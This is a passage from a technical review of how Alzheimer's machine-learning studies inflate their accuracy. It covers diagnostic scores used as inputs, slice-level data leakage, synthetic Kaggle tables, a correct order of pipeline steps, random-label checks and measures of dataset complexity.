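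*Data-driven clustering of atrophy patterns in Alzheimer's disease* filled in missing diagnoses from the CDR, labeling a score of 0 as normal, 0.5 as MCI and 1 or more as dementia. This is a reasonable way to complete a record, but a classifier given the CDR could recover those diagnoses exactly by learning the same rule.

### Which inputs are closest to the diagnosis

The table ranks common inputs from most to least closely tied to a clinical diagnosis.

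| Input | Connection to the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| CDR and its sum of boxes (the 0–18 total) | Defines the label in OASIS-1 and OASIS-2; part of ADNI's entry criteria |
| MMSE | Part of ADNI's entry criteria, but the permitted ranges overlap |
| Other memory tests | Story recall is an ADNI entry criterion and separates early from late MCI; other tests measure much the same ability |
| Daily-function questionnaires | Measure the independence that distinguishes MCI from dementia |
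| MRI | Helps clinicians see atrophy and rule out other causes |
| Fluid markers | Often unavailable to the clinician; central to biological definitions of the disease |

The order varies between cohorts. Story recall belongs above the MMSE in ADNI, where it determines whether someone is classed as a control or as having MCI. In *The MemClin project*, a study of memory clinics in the Stockholm area, cognitive tests are part of the diagnostic criteria. Clinicians there use MRI or CT for about 80% of patients and spinal-fluid markers for about 40%. The researchers plan to compare measures with different degrees of circularity and to re-diagnose patients for some studies.

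When a study defines Alzheimer's disease by its biology, fluid markers may be both inputs and part of the diagnosis. A spinal-fluid amyloid test is not independent evidence if the same test supplied the label. Using a different biomarker for the label only partly solves the problem. *Molecular and statistical weaknesses of the p-tau217/Aβ1−42 plasma ratio for alzheimer’s diagnosis* criticises validating one imperfect biomarker against another, since a shared bias can make them agree.

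A paper should list every input and state which of them the clinicians saw. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) applies a strict version of this check. Its diagnostic model receives no CDR, MMSE or other cognitive or functional test, and the software compares the model's inputs with a list of prohibited ones. When the model predicts the MMSE, the researchers also exclude composite scores that contain it, which are easy to overlook because their column headings don't mention the MMSE.

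### Accuracy with and without cognitive scores

A model can reach high accuracy with only cognitive scores and a few personal details. In *Classification of Alzheimer’s Disease with and without Imagery Using Gradient Boosted Machines*, Fulton, Dolezel and colleagues (2019) trained a sequence of small decision trees on OASIS-1, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The inputs were age, sex, education, socioeconomic status and the MMSE. The model predicted whether the CDR was above 0 with 91.3% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. The MMSE was the most important input, followed by age.

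The CDR and the MMSE both measure current impairment, so the model was predicting one measure of impairment from another. This is only partly circular, because a clinician grades the CDR rather than calculating it from the MMSE.

The way Fulton and colleagues handled missing data probably raised the model's accuracy too. They had MMSE scores for only 235 of the 416 people and gave the other 181 the median, 29, which is a healthy score. Those 181 were probably all young people without dementia, since the OASIS researchers gave the full clinical assessment mainly to older participants. If the model was right about all 181, it was right about 199 of the other 235, or 85%. Answering "no dementia" for everyone would be right for 76% of the full sample and 57% of those 235.

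*Limitations of MMSE in Cognitive Assessment* reports a balanced accuracy of 89% for a small neural network that received only age, sex and the MMSE.

Studies that use more of ADNI's clinical records have inputs that overlap more with its entry criteria. Bravo-Ortíz, Holguin-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and capsule networks vs classical ML on clinical data*, selected 27 inputs for 1,846 ADNI participants and reached 90.58% accuracy with three classes. The most informative inputs included the CDR sum of boxes, delayed story recall and a composite score that includes both story recall and the MMSE. The first two come directly from tests that ADNI used to assign people to groups. Bravo-Ortíz and colleagues point out that a clinic could collect the same scores cheaply, but the 90.58% mostly measures how well the model reproduces ADNI's grouping.

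They also summarise work by Rangegowda and colleagues, whose neural network separated people with AD from controls with 99.96% accuracy, using demographic data, progression rates and cognitive scores from ADNI. Because some AD diagnoses in ADNI are wrong, that figure mainly measures agreement with the clinicians' diagnoses.

The clearest measurements of the effect come from studies that run the same task with different inputs. Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR-VLM*, built a model that combines T1-weighted MRI, diffusion MRI (which measures the condition of the brain's white matter) and clinical data. They trained it on 1,889 ADNI participants and tested it on 474 others. The clinical data at first included the CDR sum of boxes. They then removed that score and retrained the model, leaving the MMSE, three other cognitive scores and the ApoE genotype as the clinical data.

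| Inputs | AD or control, balanced accuracy | Three classes, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, including the CDR sum of boxes | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| All, without the CDR sum of boxes | 91.3% | 68.2% |
| Clinical data only, without the CDR sum of boxes | 89.3% | 66.6% |
| T1-weighted MRI only (first version) | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Separate small network on the same clinical data | 92.4% | 70.5% |

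Removing the CDR lowered the score by only about two points, because the remaining tests contain much of the same information. Deleting the most obvious input therefore does not remove incorporation bias. The small network, which never received a scan, scored slightly higher than the full model on both tasks, although the differences could be due to chance. Gidwani and colleagues conclude that the diagnosis in this cohort is largely a function of the cognitive scores.

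Adding diffusion MRI to the clinical data did improve three-class accuracy in this experiment, by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.0). A better imaging model might have contributed more, because the imaging part of this one was poorly trained. It classified sex with only 57.5% accuracy, while networks usually exceed 90% on this task from MRI.

In an extreme case from the same study, the diagnosis itself was among the inputs. The program's second stage searched the training data for the most similar people and passed written descriptions of them to a language model, which gave a diagnosis. The model was right for 94.7% of 150 test subjects. But the descriptions included each person's diagnosis, and the program had used the test subject's own description, including the diagnosis, to choose the best matches. When Gidwani and colleagues hid the diagnoses, the same model's accuracy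 fell to 47.3%. The best of three language models reached 65.3%, while a simple majority vote among similar people reached 67.3%.

The pattern of results revealed the leak. The language model did best on people with MCI, at 98%, although the underlying model did worst on them, recognising only 55%.

Two other studies compare inputs on three-class tasks. *FastSurfer-Based Brain Morphometry and Machine-Learning Classification Across the Alzheimer’s Disease Spectrum* reports the macro-F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each class and averages the results. MRI measurements alone gave 0.49, and adding demographic and genetic data raised this to 0.53. Adding the MMSE, a short questionnaire, raised it to 0.71, more than four times the gain from all the demographic and genetic data.

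In *Can ChatGPT Diagnose Alzheimer's Disease?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-4 to classify ADNI records without any training examples. Among replies with a stated confidence of at least 25%, its accuracy was 44% with MRI measurements, 55% with cognitive tests and 71% with both. The tests included the CDR sum of boxes and story recall, yet 55% is far below what Bravo-Ortíz and colleagues achieved with similar inputs. A likely reason is that GPT-4 had no labelled examples from which to learn ADNI's cut-offs. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because GPT-4's accuracy with cognitive tests varied by about 19 points across five runs and the two studies may have used different classes.

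In *Predictive overlap, feature reduction, and robustness in Machine Learning-based cross-sectional classification*, Xia (2026) removed cognitive staging and other close proxies for the diagnosis from the records of 35,635 people in NACC. The remaining inputs were mainly age, genes, medical history and habits. The best model had an accuracy of 77.5%, but 72% of the sample had AD, and the model's balanced accuracy was 65.2%. Most of the people without AD may have had impairment from other causes, which would make the task harder than separating patients from healthy controls.

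### Tabular datasets on Kaggle

Many student projects and some published papers take their data from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. Readers need to check where these tables came from as well as what columns they contain.

The popular table *MRI and Alzheimers* contains records of real people, copied from OASIS-1 and from OASIS-2, a later release that followed 150 older adults over 373 scanning sessions. One of the table's columns is the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), so a model trained on every column can get the diagnosis directly from that rating.

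The *Alzheimer's Disease Dataset*, which Rabie El Kharoua posted in 2024, has 2,149 records that combine MMSE scores, a measure of daily function, symptoms, habits and blood measurements. The records appear to be computer-generated. The MMSE scores are spread almost evenly from 0 to 30, and age has almost no relationship with the diagnosis. In a real cohort, healthy people's scores cluster near 30 and dementia becomes more common with age.

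If a program generated the records, it also had to assign the diagnoses. Suppose it labelled people as having AD when their MMSE and daily-function scores were both low, and then reversed 5% of the labels at random. A good model would reach about 95% accuracy by learning this rule, and no model could reliably do better, because the program set the share of reversed labels. Such data are useful for learning to write code, but accuracy measured on them is not evidence about patients.

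Before trusting a shared table, readers should look for the institution that recruited the participants, the dates and the diagnostic criteria. Missing values are another clue that the data are real, since clinical records nearly always have gaps.

### When cognitive scores are legitimate inputs

Clinicians use cognitive scores because they are cheap, quick and informative, and a diagnostic tool that ignored them would lose useful information. A model that reproduces clinicians' judgement can also be useful. *Learning From Clinical Consensus Diagnosis in India* describes a model trained on the agreed diagnoses of a panel of clinicians in a national survey of people aged 60 or over. It agreed with the panel's final diagnoses about as well as the individual clinicians did. The researchers propose using it to classify survey participants whom the panel has not assessed, or to replace one of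 the panel's clinicians. Incorporation bias does no harm in these uses because the stated aim is to reproduce the panel's decisions.

The problem begins when a paper presents the same result as evidence that the model detects disease or that its scans are informative. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) recommends always reporting the image-only result next to the combined one. In that study, an image model trained to match descriptions that included cognitive scores performed near chance at separating MCI from controls when given only the scans. The test set was small and the researchers ran each version once, but the result suggests that cognitive scores can make a model learn less from the scan. A paper should also report the accuracy of the cognitive scores alone, since the scan's contribution is the difference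 between that accuracy and the combined accuracy.

It is fairer to use these scores for forecasting, because today's test did not determine a diagnosis made three years later. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning* therefore allows cognitive tests for forecasting but not for diagnosis. Forecasting is also much harder. Bloch and Friedrich (2021) gave their models three cognitive scores along with brain volumes and reached only about 66% in telling stable from progressive MCI. Some circularity remains, since clinicians use the same tests at later visits and someone who starts just above a cut-off needs only a small decline to cross it.

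Autopsy findings and amyloid scans are more independent, as long as nobody used them to select the participants. They can also show differences that cognitive scores miss. In ADNI, for example, Landau and colleagues found that amyloid-negative AD patients had the same average MMSE score at the start as amyloid-positive ones.

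## Check how the data were divided between training and testing

A model that receives only brain scans can still score well without detecting disease if the same people appear in both the training and test data. It can learn what each person's brain looks like and which diagnosis goes with it. Researchers prevent this with a subject-level split, which puts all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set. Many instead use a slice-level split, pooling the two-dimensional slices from all scans and dividing them at random.

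### How a model recognises people

Neighbouring slices of a brain look almost the same because they share the outline of the skull, the pattern of folds, the position of the head and the noise of the scanner. Suppose researchers take eight slices from each person and randomly assign 80% of all slices to training. For any test slice, the chance that none of that person's other seven slices is in the training set is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. The network can therefore get nearly every test slice right by matching it to a training slice from the same person and repeating that slice's label.

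Three-dimensional networks use the whole scan as one example, so slices of the same scan cannot end up in both the training and test sets, but repeat scans of the same person can. Wen and colleagues selected 330 ADNI controls who had 1,830 scanning sessions, an average of 5.5 each. If researchers divide the data by scan instead of by person, most test scans will have an earlier or later scan of the same brain in the training set.

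*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) showed that a model can separate people with depression from controls perfectly without learning any sign of the disease. The researchers cut recordings of the brain's electrical activity into short segments and trained a classifier only to recognise which person a segment came from. They then looked up that person's diagnosis, which gave an AUC of 1.000. A model trained on the diagnoses reached an AUC of 0.959 per person under a subject-level split, so the recordings probably did contain some sign of depression.

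### Four causes of leakage

Wen and colleagues define data leakage as the use of test data in any part of training, and list four main causes.

A **wrong split** puts data from one person in both the training and test sets. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bäckström and colleagues in which dividing repeat scans by image instead of by person raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

A **late split** happens when researchers process the whole dataset before dividing it. Many create extra training images by flipping or slightly rotating the originals. If they do this before the split, a scan can end up in the training set and its rotated copy in the test set. Choosing which measurements to use before the split has a similar effect. Among 10,000 measurements of noise from 100 people, about 500 will differ between patients and controls at the 5% significance level. If researchers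 pick those 500 using all 100 people, the measurements will also separate patients from controls in the test set, because the researchers used the test subjects' data to choose them.

**Biased transfer learning** can occur when researchers train a network on one task, adapt it to another, and test it on people from the first training set. For example, they might train it on AD patients and 80 of 100 controls, then adapt it to separate MCI from controls. If they draw 20 test controls at random from the same 100, the network will already have been trained to label about 16 of them as controls. Wen and colleagues suspected this problem in one of the studies they surveyed.

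The last cause is the **lack of an independent test set**. Researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. If they choose the settings with the best test accuracy, that accuracy is probably partly due to luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 100 test subjects, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, and the best of 20 independent results would average about 87%. The actual inflation is smaller because all the settings are tested on the same people. Choosing among whole pipelines by test accuracy inflates the result in the same way.

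### The survey of 32 studies

Wen and colleagues looked for these faults in the 32 neural-network studies they surveyed. They found clear leakage in six and possible leakage in ten others, whose descriptions were too vague to rule it out. The true number may be higher, because they did not count studies that chose a network's design by its test accuracy, since few papers explain how they chose the design.

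Their table of results allows a comparison on a single task, distinguishing AD from controls. The figures below mix accuracy and balanced accuracy, as the studies do, and leave out the result Bäckström and colleagues obtained by deliberately leaking data.

| Leakage | Studies | Range | Median | Studies above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None detected | 13 | 76–91% | 88% | 0 |
| Possible or clear | 11 | 85–100% | 96% | 6 |

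Every result above 91% came from a study with possible or clear leakage. The studies also differed in their participants and image processing, so leakage may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues reported 99%, one of the highest results, but two later teams that ran their published code both obtained 82%.

Slices were the most troublesome input. Wen and colleagues found that 10 of the 11 studies that used them had suspected data leakage, a misleading accuracy on classes of very unequal size, or both.

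### Experiments with deliberate leakage

To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues trained the same two-dimensional network under both kinds of split, using 129 slices from each person. Before any training, they set aside 100 AD patients and 100 controls from ADNI and did not use their data until the end of the paper's peer review. The table gives balanced accuracy for distinguishing AD patients from controls.

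| Split | Validation | Untouched ADNI subjects | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice-level | 100% | 75% | 80% | 68% |
| Subject-level | 79% | 76% | 76% | 65% |

The two networks classified new people about equally well, but leakage had added about 25 points to the validation score. A paper that reports 99% accuracy from a slice-level split may therefore describe an ordinary model, and its readers cannot tell how good that model is.

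In *How You Split Matters*, Rumala (2023) tested the effects of repeat scans and late splits on a three-dimensional network trained to separate controls, MCI and AD. The study used scans of 111 people from ADNI and altered copies of those scans. Rumala then tested the trained networks on 26 other people.

| Split | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on 26 other people |
|---|---|---|
| By person | 67% | 42% |
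| By scan | 97% | 39% |
| After making altered copies | 81% | 40% |

All three networks did only slightly better on new people than the 33% expected from random guessing. The order of the first column is informative, but the accuracy of the network with the correct split also fell by 25 points. Two likely reasons are that 111 people were too few to train on and that the 26 others differed from them. A subject-level split removes one source of error, but it does not make a small study reliable.

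### A 96% score on random labels

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) report the most detailed measurements in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. They used four sets of scans. Two covered Alzheimer's disease, one from OASIS-1 and one from ADNI, each with 100 patients and 100 controls. The other two covered newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease, with 200 people from the public PPMI collection and 34 from a hospital in Versilia, Italy. The researchers also drew ten random samples of 34 people from the OASIS set to study the effect of sample size.

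From each scan they took the eight slices with the most varied brightness. They started with three networks already trained on ordinary photographs: ResNet-18 and two versions of VGG16. In one version of VGG16 they retrained only the last layers, and in the other they retrained every layer. They trained and tested each network under both kinds of split and measured accuracy per slice.

Finally, they randomly labeled each person in the OASIS set "patient" or "control". Since these labels are unrelated to the brain, no sound test can give an accuracy much above 50%. The table shows averages across the three networks.

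| Dataset | People | Subject-level split | Slice-level split | Largest gain for one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 200 | 67% | 97% | 31 points |
| ADNI | 200 | 68% | 96% | 29 points |
| OASIS, small samples | 34 | 55% | 99% | 45 points |
| PPMI (Parkinson's) | 200 | 48% | 95% | 48 points |
| Versilia (Parkinson's) | 34 | 49% | 95% | 55 points |
| OASIS, random labels | 200 | 51% | 95% | 46 points |

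The best network reached 96% accuracy on random labels. On both Parkinson's datasets, the networks had learned nothing that applied to new people, yet they appeared almost perfect under the slice-level split. Reducing the OASIS set from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy under the subject-level split, as expected with less training data, but raised it under the slice-level split because there were fewer brains to tell apart.

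A simple calculation shows that recognising people could account for the whole of the OASIS result. Suppose a network recognises a share *r* of the test slices and always labels those correctly, and has accuracy *a* on the rest. Then

measured accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*

With random labels, *a* is 50%, so a measured accuracy of 95% implies that *r* is about 90%. If *r* is the same with the real labels, where *a* is 67%, the predicted accuracy is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.67, or about 97%, which is what Yagis and colleagues measured.

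The size of the gap depends partly on how well Yagis and colleagues trained their networks. Under the subject-level split, ResNet-18 labelled all of its OASIS training slices correctly but only 69% of its test slices, a sign that it had fitted the individuals in the training set too closely. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that better training might have raised the subject-level accuracy and narrowed the gap.

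Yagis and colleagues also used the 200 people in Hon and Khan's dataset, on which a VGG16 network had scored 96%. They report that the controls averaged 75.5 years and the patients 76.7, and that the youngest control was 59, so young controls cannot explain the high score. Hon and Khan's published code confirms that they divided the data by slice.

### The scoping review of 44 studies

Young and colleagues looked for the same pattern across the literature. They rated a study as low risk if it confirmed a subject-level split and described its testing clearly, and as high risk if it split the data by slice or brain region, had no separate test or validation set, or had several other serious faults. They rated studies with unclear descriptions in between.

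| Risk of leakage | Studies | Accuracy range | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% |
| Moderate | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% |

The accuracy ranges for low-risk and high-risk studies do not overlap. This fits the experiments but is weaker evidence than they provide, because the 44 studies used different inputs, including MRI, electrical recordings, speech and urine, and different tasks. If the low-risk group contained more of the harder tasks, such as predicting progression from MCI, its accuracy would be lower even without leakage in the high-risk group. The rating scheme is also new, and Young and colleagues say that nobody has validated it. Their only within-study comparison, a drop from 94% to 66%, comes from Yagis and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence.

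The table is also a poor guide to any one paper. An accuracy of 93% on AD against controls doesn't prove leakage just because 27 other studies reported no more than 90%, but it is a reason to look for the sentence that describes the split.

Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The first figure is two studies out of three, and the second is about two out of 21. Rating one of the first three studies differently would have changed 66.7% to 33% or 100%. Practice may well have improved, but there are too few studies to tell by how much. The review also includes only one study from 2024 and none from later.

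### Slice-level splits in 2026

Slice-level splits remain common in studies that sort people into four stages. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* (Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu, 2026) lists nine earlier studies of this kind, all of which divided their data by slice.

Much of the four-stage work uses one Kaggle collection of 6,400 slices, which does not record whose brain each slice shows. *A Cross-Paradigm CNN–Swin Transformer Ensemble with Super-Resolution Enhancement for Multi-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) gives this as the reason for dividing the data by slice.

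The collection has 3,200 slices labelled as no dementia, 2,240 as very mild, 896 as mild and 64 as moderate. Dividing these counts by 32 gives 100, 70, 28 and 2. OASIS-1 has exactly 70 people with very mild dementia, 28 with mild and 2 with moderate, so the collection is almost certainly 32 slices from each of 200 people in OASIS-1. With only two people, the moderate class cannot be split by subject into training, validation and test sets. A model that appears to recognise moderate dementia in this collection may only be recognising those two people.

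Deenadayalan and colleagues reached 95.94% accuracy on this collection and called the figure an upper bound because of the slice-level split. To gauge the overlap, they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and compared each test slice with all the training slices. For 91% of the test slices, they found a training slice with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. The 91% figure is hard to interpret because slices from different people may also look very similar at such a low resolution, and the team did not measure that similarity.

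Their other results are more troubling. When they retrained the model three times with different random starting points, accuracy was 52%, 29% and 53%. Always answering "no dementia" would score 50%. They say they cannot explain why these results differ from the main one. So a slice-level split makes a very high score possible, but the network still has to train well enough to benefit from it. They also tested the main model on OASIS, as an independent dataset, and got 71%. If the Kaggle slices do come from OASIS-1, that test probably included people from the training data.

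Some collections allow a split by person. In *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) worked out which person each slice came from in a larger Kaggle collection of OASIS slices. Accuracy fell from 99% with a slice-level split to 79% on 53 new people. Labelling everyone in the collection as having no dementia would be right for 78% of them.

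Readers should not rely on the phrase "leakage-free". *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer's Disease Staging Using MRI* (2026) uses it for a procedure that divides the images before creating altered copies. This keeps copies of training images out of the test set, but the paper also treats slices as independent, and slices from the same brain are not.

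Other four-class and multi-class studies from 2026 divide the data correctly. *PredatorNet* (2026) groups slices by participant number before splitting. *MambaKAN* (2026), which uses functional MRI, a scan of brain activity over time, keeps all of a person's sessions together and publishes the list of who is in each set. It also averages the 54 predictions for each person. Clear papers, such as *MambaKAN*, give the number of people in each set and each class. If a paper counts only images, the data may have been split by slice.

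### The correct order of steps

The order matters because each step can pass on information to the next.

1. Make a list with one row per person, and remove anyone who does not meet the criteria.
2. Set aside the test subjects, with a similar mix of diagnoses, ages and sexes to the rest. Save the list.
3. Divide the remaining people into training and validation sets. Every slice, repeat scan and altered copy goes wherever its owner goes.
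4. Check by program that no person's identifier appears in two sets. Checking that no image appears twice is not enough.
5. Fit everything that learns from data on the training set only. This includes the choice of measurements, corrections for age and any earlier training on a related task. Steps that treat each scan separately, such as aligning it to a fixed standard brain, can come before the split.
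6. Choose the settings by validation accuracy.
7. Combine the predictions for a person's slices into one. Wen and colleagues average the probabilities and give more weight to slice positions that were more accurate in validation.
8. Run the finished model once on the test subjects, and calculate accuracy and its confidence interval per person.

Step 8 matters for precision as well as bias. Deenadayalan and colleagues report a confidence interval of 94.7% to 97.1%, which treats their 960 test slices as independent. If the slices come from at most 200 people, the interval should be wider.

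When there are too few people for a separate test set, researchers can replace steps 2 and 6 with nested cross-validation, which uses one loop of splits inside another. Suppose a study has 200 people. The outer loop divides them into five groups of 40 and holds one group back for testing. The inner loop runs five-fold cross-validation on the other 160 for every candidate setting. The researchers choose the setting with the best average result, retrain on all 160 people and test once on the 40. They then repeat this with each of the other outer groups.

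Nested cross-validation requires many training runs. Yagis and colleagues compared five learning rates and four rates of decay, or 20 combinations. With five groups in each loop, each outer group required 100 training runs to choose the settings and one more to retrain, for a total of 505. Wen and colleagues used nested cross-validation only for their support vector machine and relied on the untouched test set for their networks.

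The five outer groups may lead to five different choices of settings, so the average describes the procedure rather than one finished model. Nested cross-validation also does not protect against splitting the data incorrectly. Yagis and colleagues used it throughout, including for the network that scored 96% on random labels.

### Testing the pipeline with random labels

A good final check on a pipeline is to shuffle the diagnoses among the people, repeat every step from choosing the measurements to calculating the final score, and see whether balanced accuracy drops to about 50%. With 200 people, a single run should score between about 43% and 57%, and the average of many runs should be much closer to 50%. A higher average means that information from the test data is getting into training.

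Researchers must shuffle the labels by person, so that all slices from one brain get the same label. If they shuffle the labels of individual slices, one brain will have some slices marked "patient" and others marked "control". Recognising the person then no longer reveals the label, so a pipeline with a slice-level split will pass the test.

A score of 50% could also mean that the program is broken and cannot learn. Wen and colleagues therefore ran a second check with artificial data that any working classifier should separate. They darkened the left half of the brain in one group and the right half in the other, and all their pipelines scored 100%. They also made noisy copies of a single person's scan, assigned them to classes at random and got 50%.

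A test with random labels will not reveal biased transfer learning unless researchers use the same shuffled labels for both tasks. It also cannot detect a model that relies on age, the scanner or a cognitive score used in the diagnosis, because shuffling breaks the link between those properties and the label.

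## Measure how hard the dataset is

A pipeline that passes the random-label test can still score 90% on one dataset and 65% on another, because some groups of people are easier to tell apart than others. Dataset complexity is how hard the classes in a dataset are to separate. It increases when patients' and controls' measurements overlap, when there are more classes, and when one class contains several conditions. It also increases when there are so many measurements per person that a model can find patterns that exist only in its training data.

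### How overlap limits accuracy

If a patient and a control have identical measurements, no algorithm can label both correctly except by luck. For one measurement, the resulting limit on accuracy is easy to calculate. Suppose a study has equal numbers of patients and controls, and hippocampal volume follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation in both groups. Let *d* be the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. The best rule gives each person the label whose curve is higher at that person's value. The curves cross midway between the means, so the best cut-off is *d*/2 standard deviations from each mean. A control falls on the correct side of it with probability Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and so does a patient. Therefore

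best possible accuracy = Φ(*d*/2)

| Distance between means (*d*) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

Readers can also use the formula in reverse. An accuracy of 95% requires a distance of 3.3 standard deviations, and 99% requires 4.7.

The next table applies the formula to MMSE scores, using the means and standard deviations that Samper-González and colleagues report for 1,159 ADNI participants.

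| Groups | Mean MMSE | *d* | Best accuracy from the MMSE alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls and AD | 29.0 and 23.2 | 3.4 | 96% |
| MCI and AD | 27.8 and 23.2 | 2.4 | 88% |
| Controls and MCI | 29.0 and 27.8 | 0.8 | 65% |
| Stable and progressive MCI | 28.1 and 27.0 | 0.7 | 63% |

These are approximations because MMSE scores cannot exceed 30 and do not follow a bell curve. ADNI also used the MMSE to assign people to groups, which makes the groups in the first two rows look easier to tell apart than they would with a brain measurement.

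Several measurements together can classify more accurately than one. If they are independent within each group, their distances combine as *d*² = *d*₁² + *d*₂² + …, so ten measurements with a distance of 0.5 each give a combined distance of 1.6 and a best accuracy of 79%. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the combined distance is only 0.7 and the best accuracy 63%. Atrophy often affects many brain regions at once, so their measurements are correlated, and adding more regions usually helps less than it would if they were independent.

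### Removing borderline people

Researchers can raise *d*, and therefore the score, by leaving out people near the boundary. Suppose *d* is 2 and a model uses the best cut-off on 1,000 people. The table shows the effect of excluding everyone within half a standard deviation of that cut-off.

| | People | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 841 | 84% |
| Near the cut-off | 242 | 150 | 62% |
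| Everyone else | 758 | 691 | 91% |

The exclusion raises *d* from 2.0 to 2.7 and accuracy by seven percentage points with the same model. Entry criteria that leave gaps between the groups, as ADNI's do, have a similar effect.

Selection can also make a task harder. *Yet Another ADNI Machine Learning Paper?* (2017) reports balanced accuracy for a linear support vector machine on FDG PET scans. Keeping only patients with amyloid and controls without it raised balanced accuracy from 91.1% to 94.4%. For predicting progression from MCI, keeping only people with amyloid in both groups lowered it from 75.2% to 72.8%. A likely reason is that this removed the people who were easiest to recognise as stable. In the ADNI sample of Samper-González and colleagues, 147 of 265 people with stable MCI had no amyloid, compared with 10 of 94 with progressive MCI. The smaller training sets may also have contributed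 to the drop.

### More classes, mixed classes and many measurements

Adding a class between two others sharply lowers the best possible accuracy. Suppose the mean scores of controls and AD patients are two standard deviations apart, and the mean for people with MCI is halfway between them. The best rule uses two cut-offs, each half a standard deviation from the nearest means. It correctly classifies about 69% of controls and 69% of AD patients, but only 38% of people with MCI, because their scores can fall past either cut-off. The average across the three groups is 59%, compared with 84% for controls and AD patients alone.

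Variety within a class has a similar effect. Suppose three-quarters of the patients have a mean three standard deviations from the controls' mean, but the rest have an unusual form of the disease and a mean only 0.5 standard deviations away. With the cut-off at 1.5, the model detects 93% of the typical patients and 16% of the others. No cut-off gives a balanced accuracy above 84%, although 93% would be possible if all the patients were typical.

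Having many measurements per person makes learning harder, even if the groups differ clearly. Diogo, Ferreira and Prata (2022), in *Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease using machine learning*, extracted 694 brain measurements per person and trained on 379 people from ADNI. With more measurements than people, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training subjects perfectly, even if their labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the groups differ. Diogo and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the training procedure choose how many measurements to keep.

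### Measures of dataset complexity

Researchers have proposed many ways to score these properties before training a full model. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia et al., 2019) surveys them and provides software for 22 of them. The following example uses invented hippocampal volumes for four patients and four controls.

| Person | Volume (ml) | Nearest person is a | Three nearest people in the other class |
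|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4.6 | Patient | 1 |
| Patient B | 5.0 | Patient | 1 |
| Patient C | 5.3 | Patient | 1 |
| Patient D | 6.5 | Control | 3 |
| Control E | 6.1 | Patient | 2 |
| Control F | 6.8 | Patient | 1 |
| Control G | 7.2 | Control | 1 |
| Control H | 7.5 | Control | 1 |

Fisher's discriminant ratio compares the variation between the classes with the variation inside them. The patients' mean is 5.35 ml, the controls' 6.90 and the overall mean 6.125. Each class mean is therefore 0.775 from the overall mean, and the variation between classes is 8 × 0.775² = 4.81. The squared distances of the eight people from their own class means add up to 3.11. The ratio *r* is 4.81 / 3.11 = 1.55. Lorena and colleagues convert the ratio of the best single measurement into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means harder:

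F1 = 1 / (1 + *r*) = 0.39

This F1 is unrelated to the F1 score for a model's predictions. With two classes of equal size, *r* equals *d*²/4, so the distance *d* can be calculated from the score. Here *d* is 2.5, and the formula gives a best accuracy of 89%. The best cut-off in the example, 5.7 ml, classifies seven of the eight people correctly.

The table lists F1 and four other measures, all on scales where higher means harder.

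| Measure | Definition | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Defined above | 0.39 | Measurements that separate the classes only in combination |
| N1 | Join everyone with the shortest possible set of links, then take the share of people linked to the other class | 0.50 | Whether the classes overlap or just lie close together |
| N2 | *q* / (1 + *q*), where *q* is the total distance to the nearest person in the same class divided by the total distance to the nearest person in the other class | 0.39 | Whether a high value comes from overlap or from widely scattered classes |
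| N3 | Share of people whose nearest neighbour is in the other class | 0.38 | How separable the classes would be with a better definition of distance |
| T2 | Measurements divided by people | 0.13 | Whether the measurements are informative |

F1 can mislead when features separate the groups only in combination. Healthy ageing also shrinks the hippocampus, so neither hippocampal volume nor age may separate the groups well alone, but a sloping line on a plot of the two might. F1 would then make the dataset look hard, while a measure based on a linear classifier would make it look easy. Lorena and colleagues therefore advise using several measures together.

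They also warn that the scores describe only the available sample. If researchers calculate F1 from 10,000 measurements of noise on 50 patients and 50 controls, the measurement with the largest difference between the groups will differ by about 0.8 standard deviations by chance. That difference would suggest that 66% accuracy is possible, although the true figure is 50%.

T2, the number of measurements per person, is a poor predictor of accuracy by itself. Wen and colleagues gave their whole-brain network scans of about 6.3 million voxels each, so T2 would be in the thousands even with a thousand people. The network still reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on held-out ADNI subjects, because neighbouring voxels carry much the same information. A related measure, T3, is the number of components needed to retain 95% of the variation in the measurements, divided by the number of people.

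### Instance hardness

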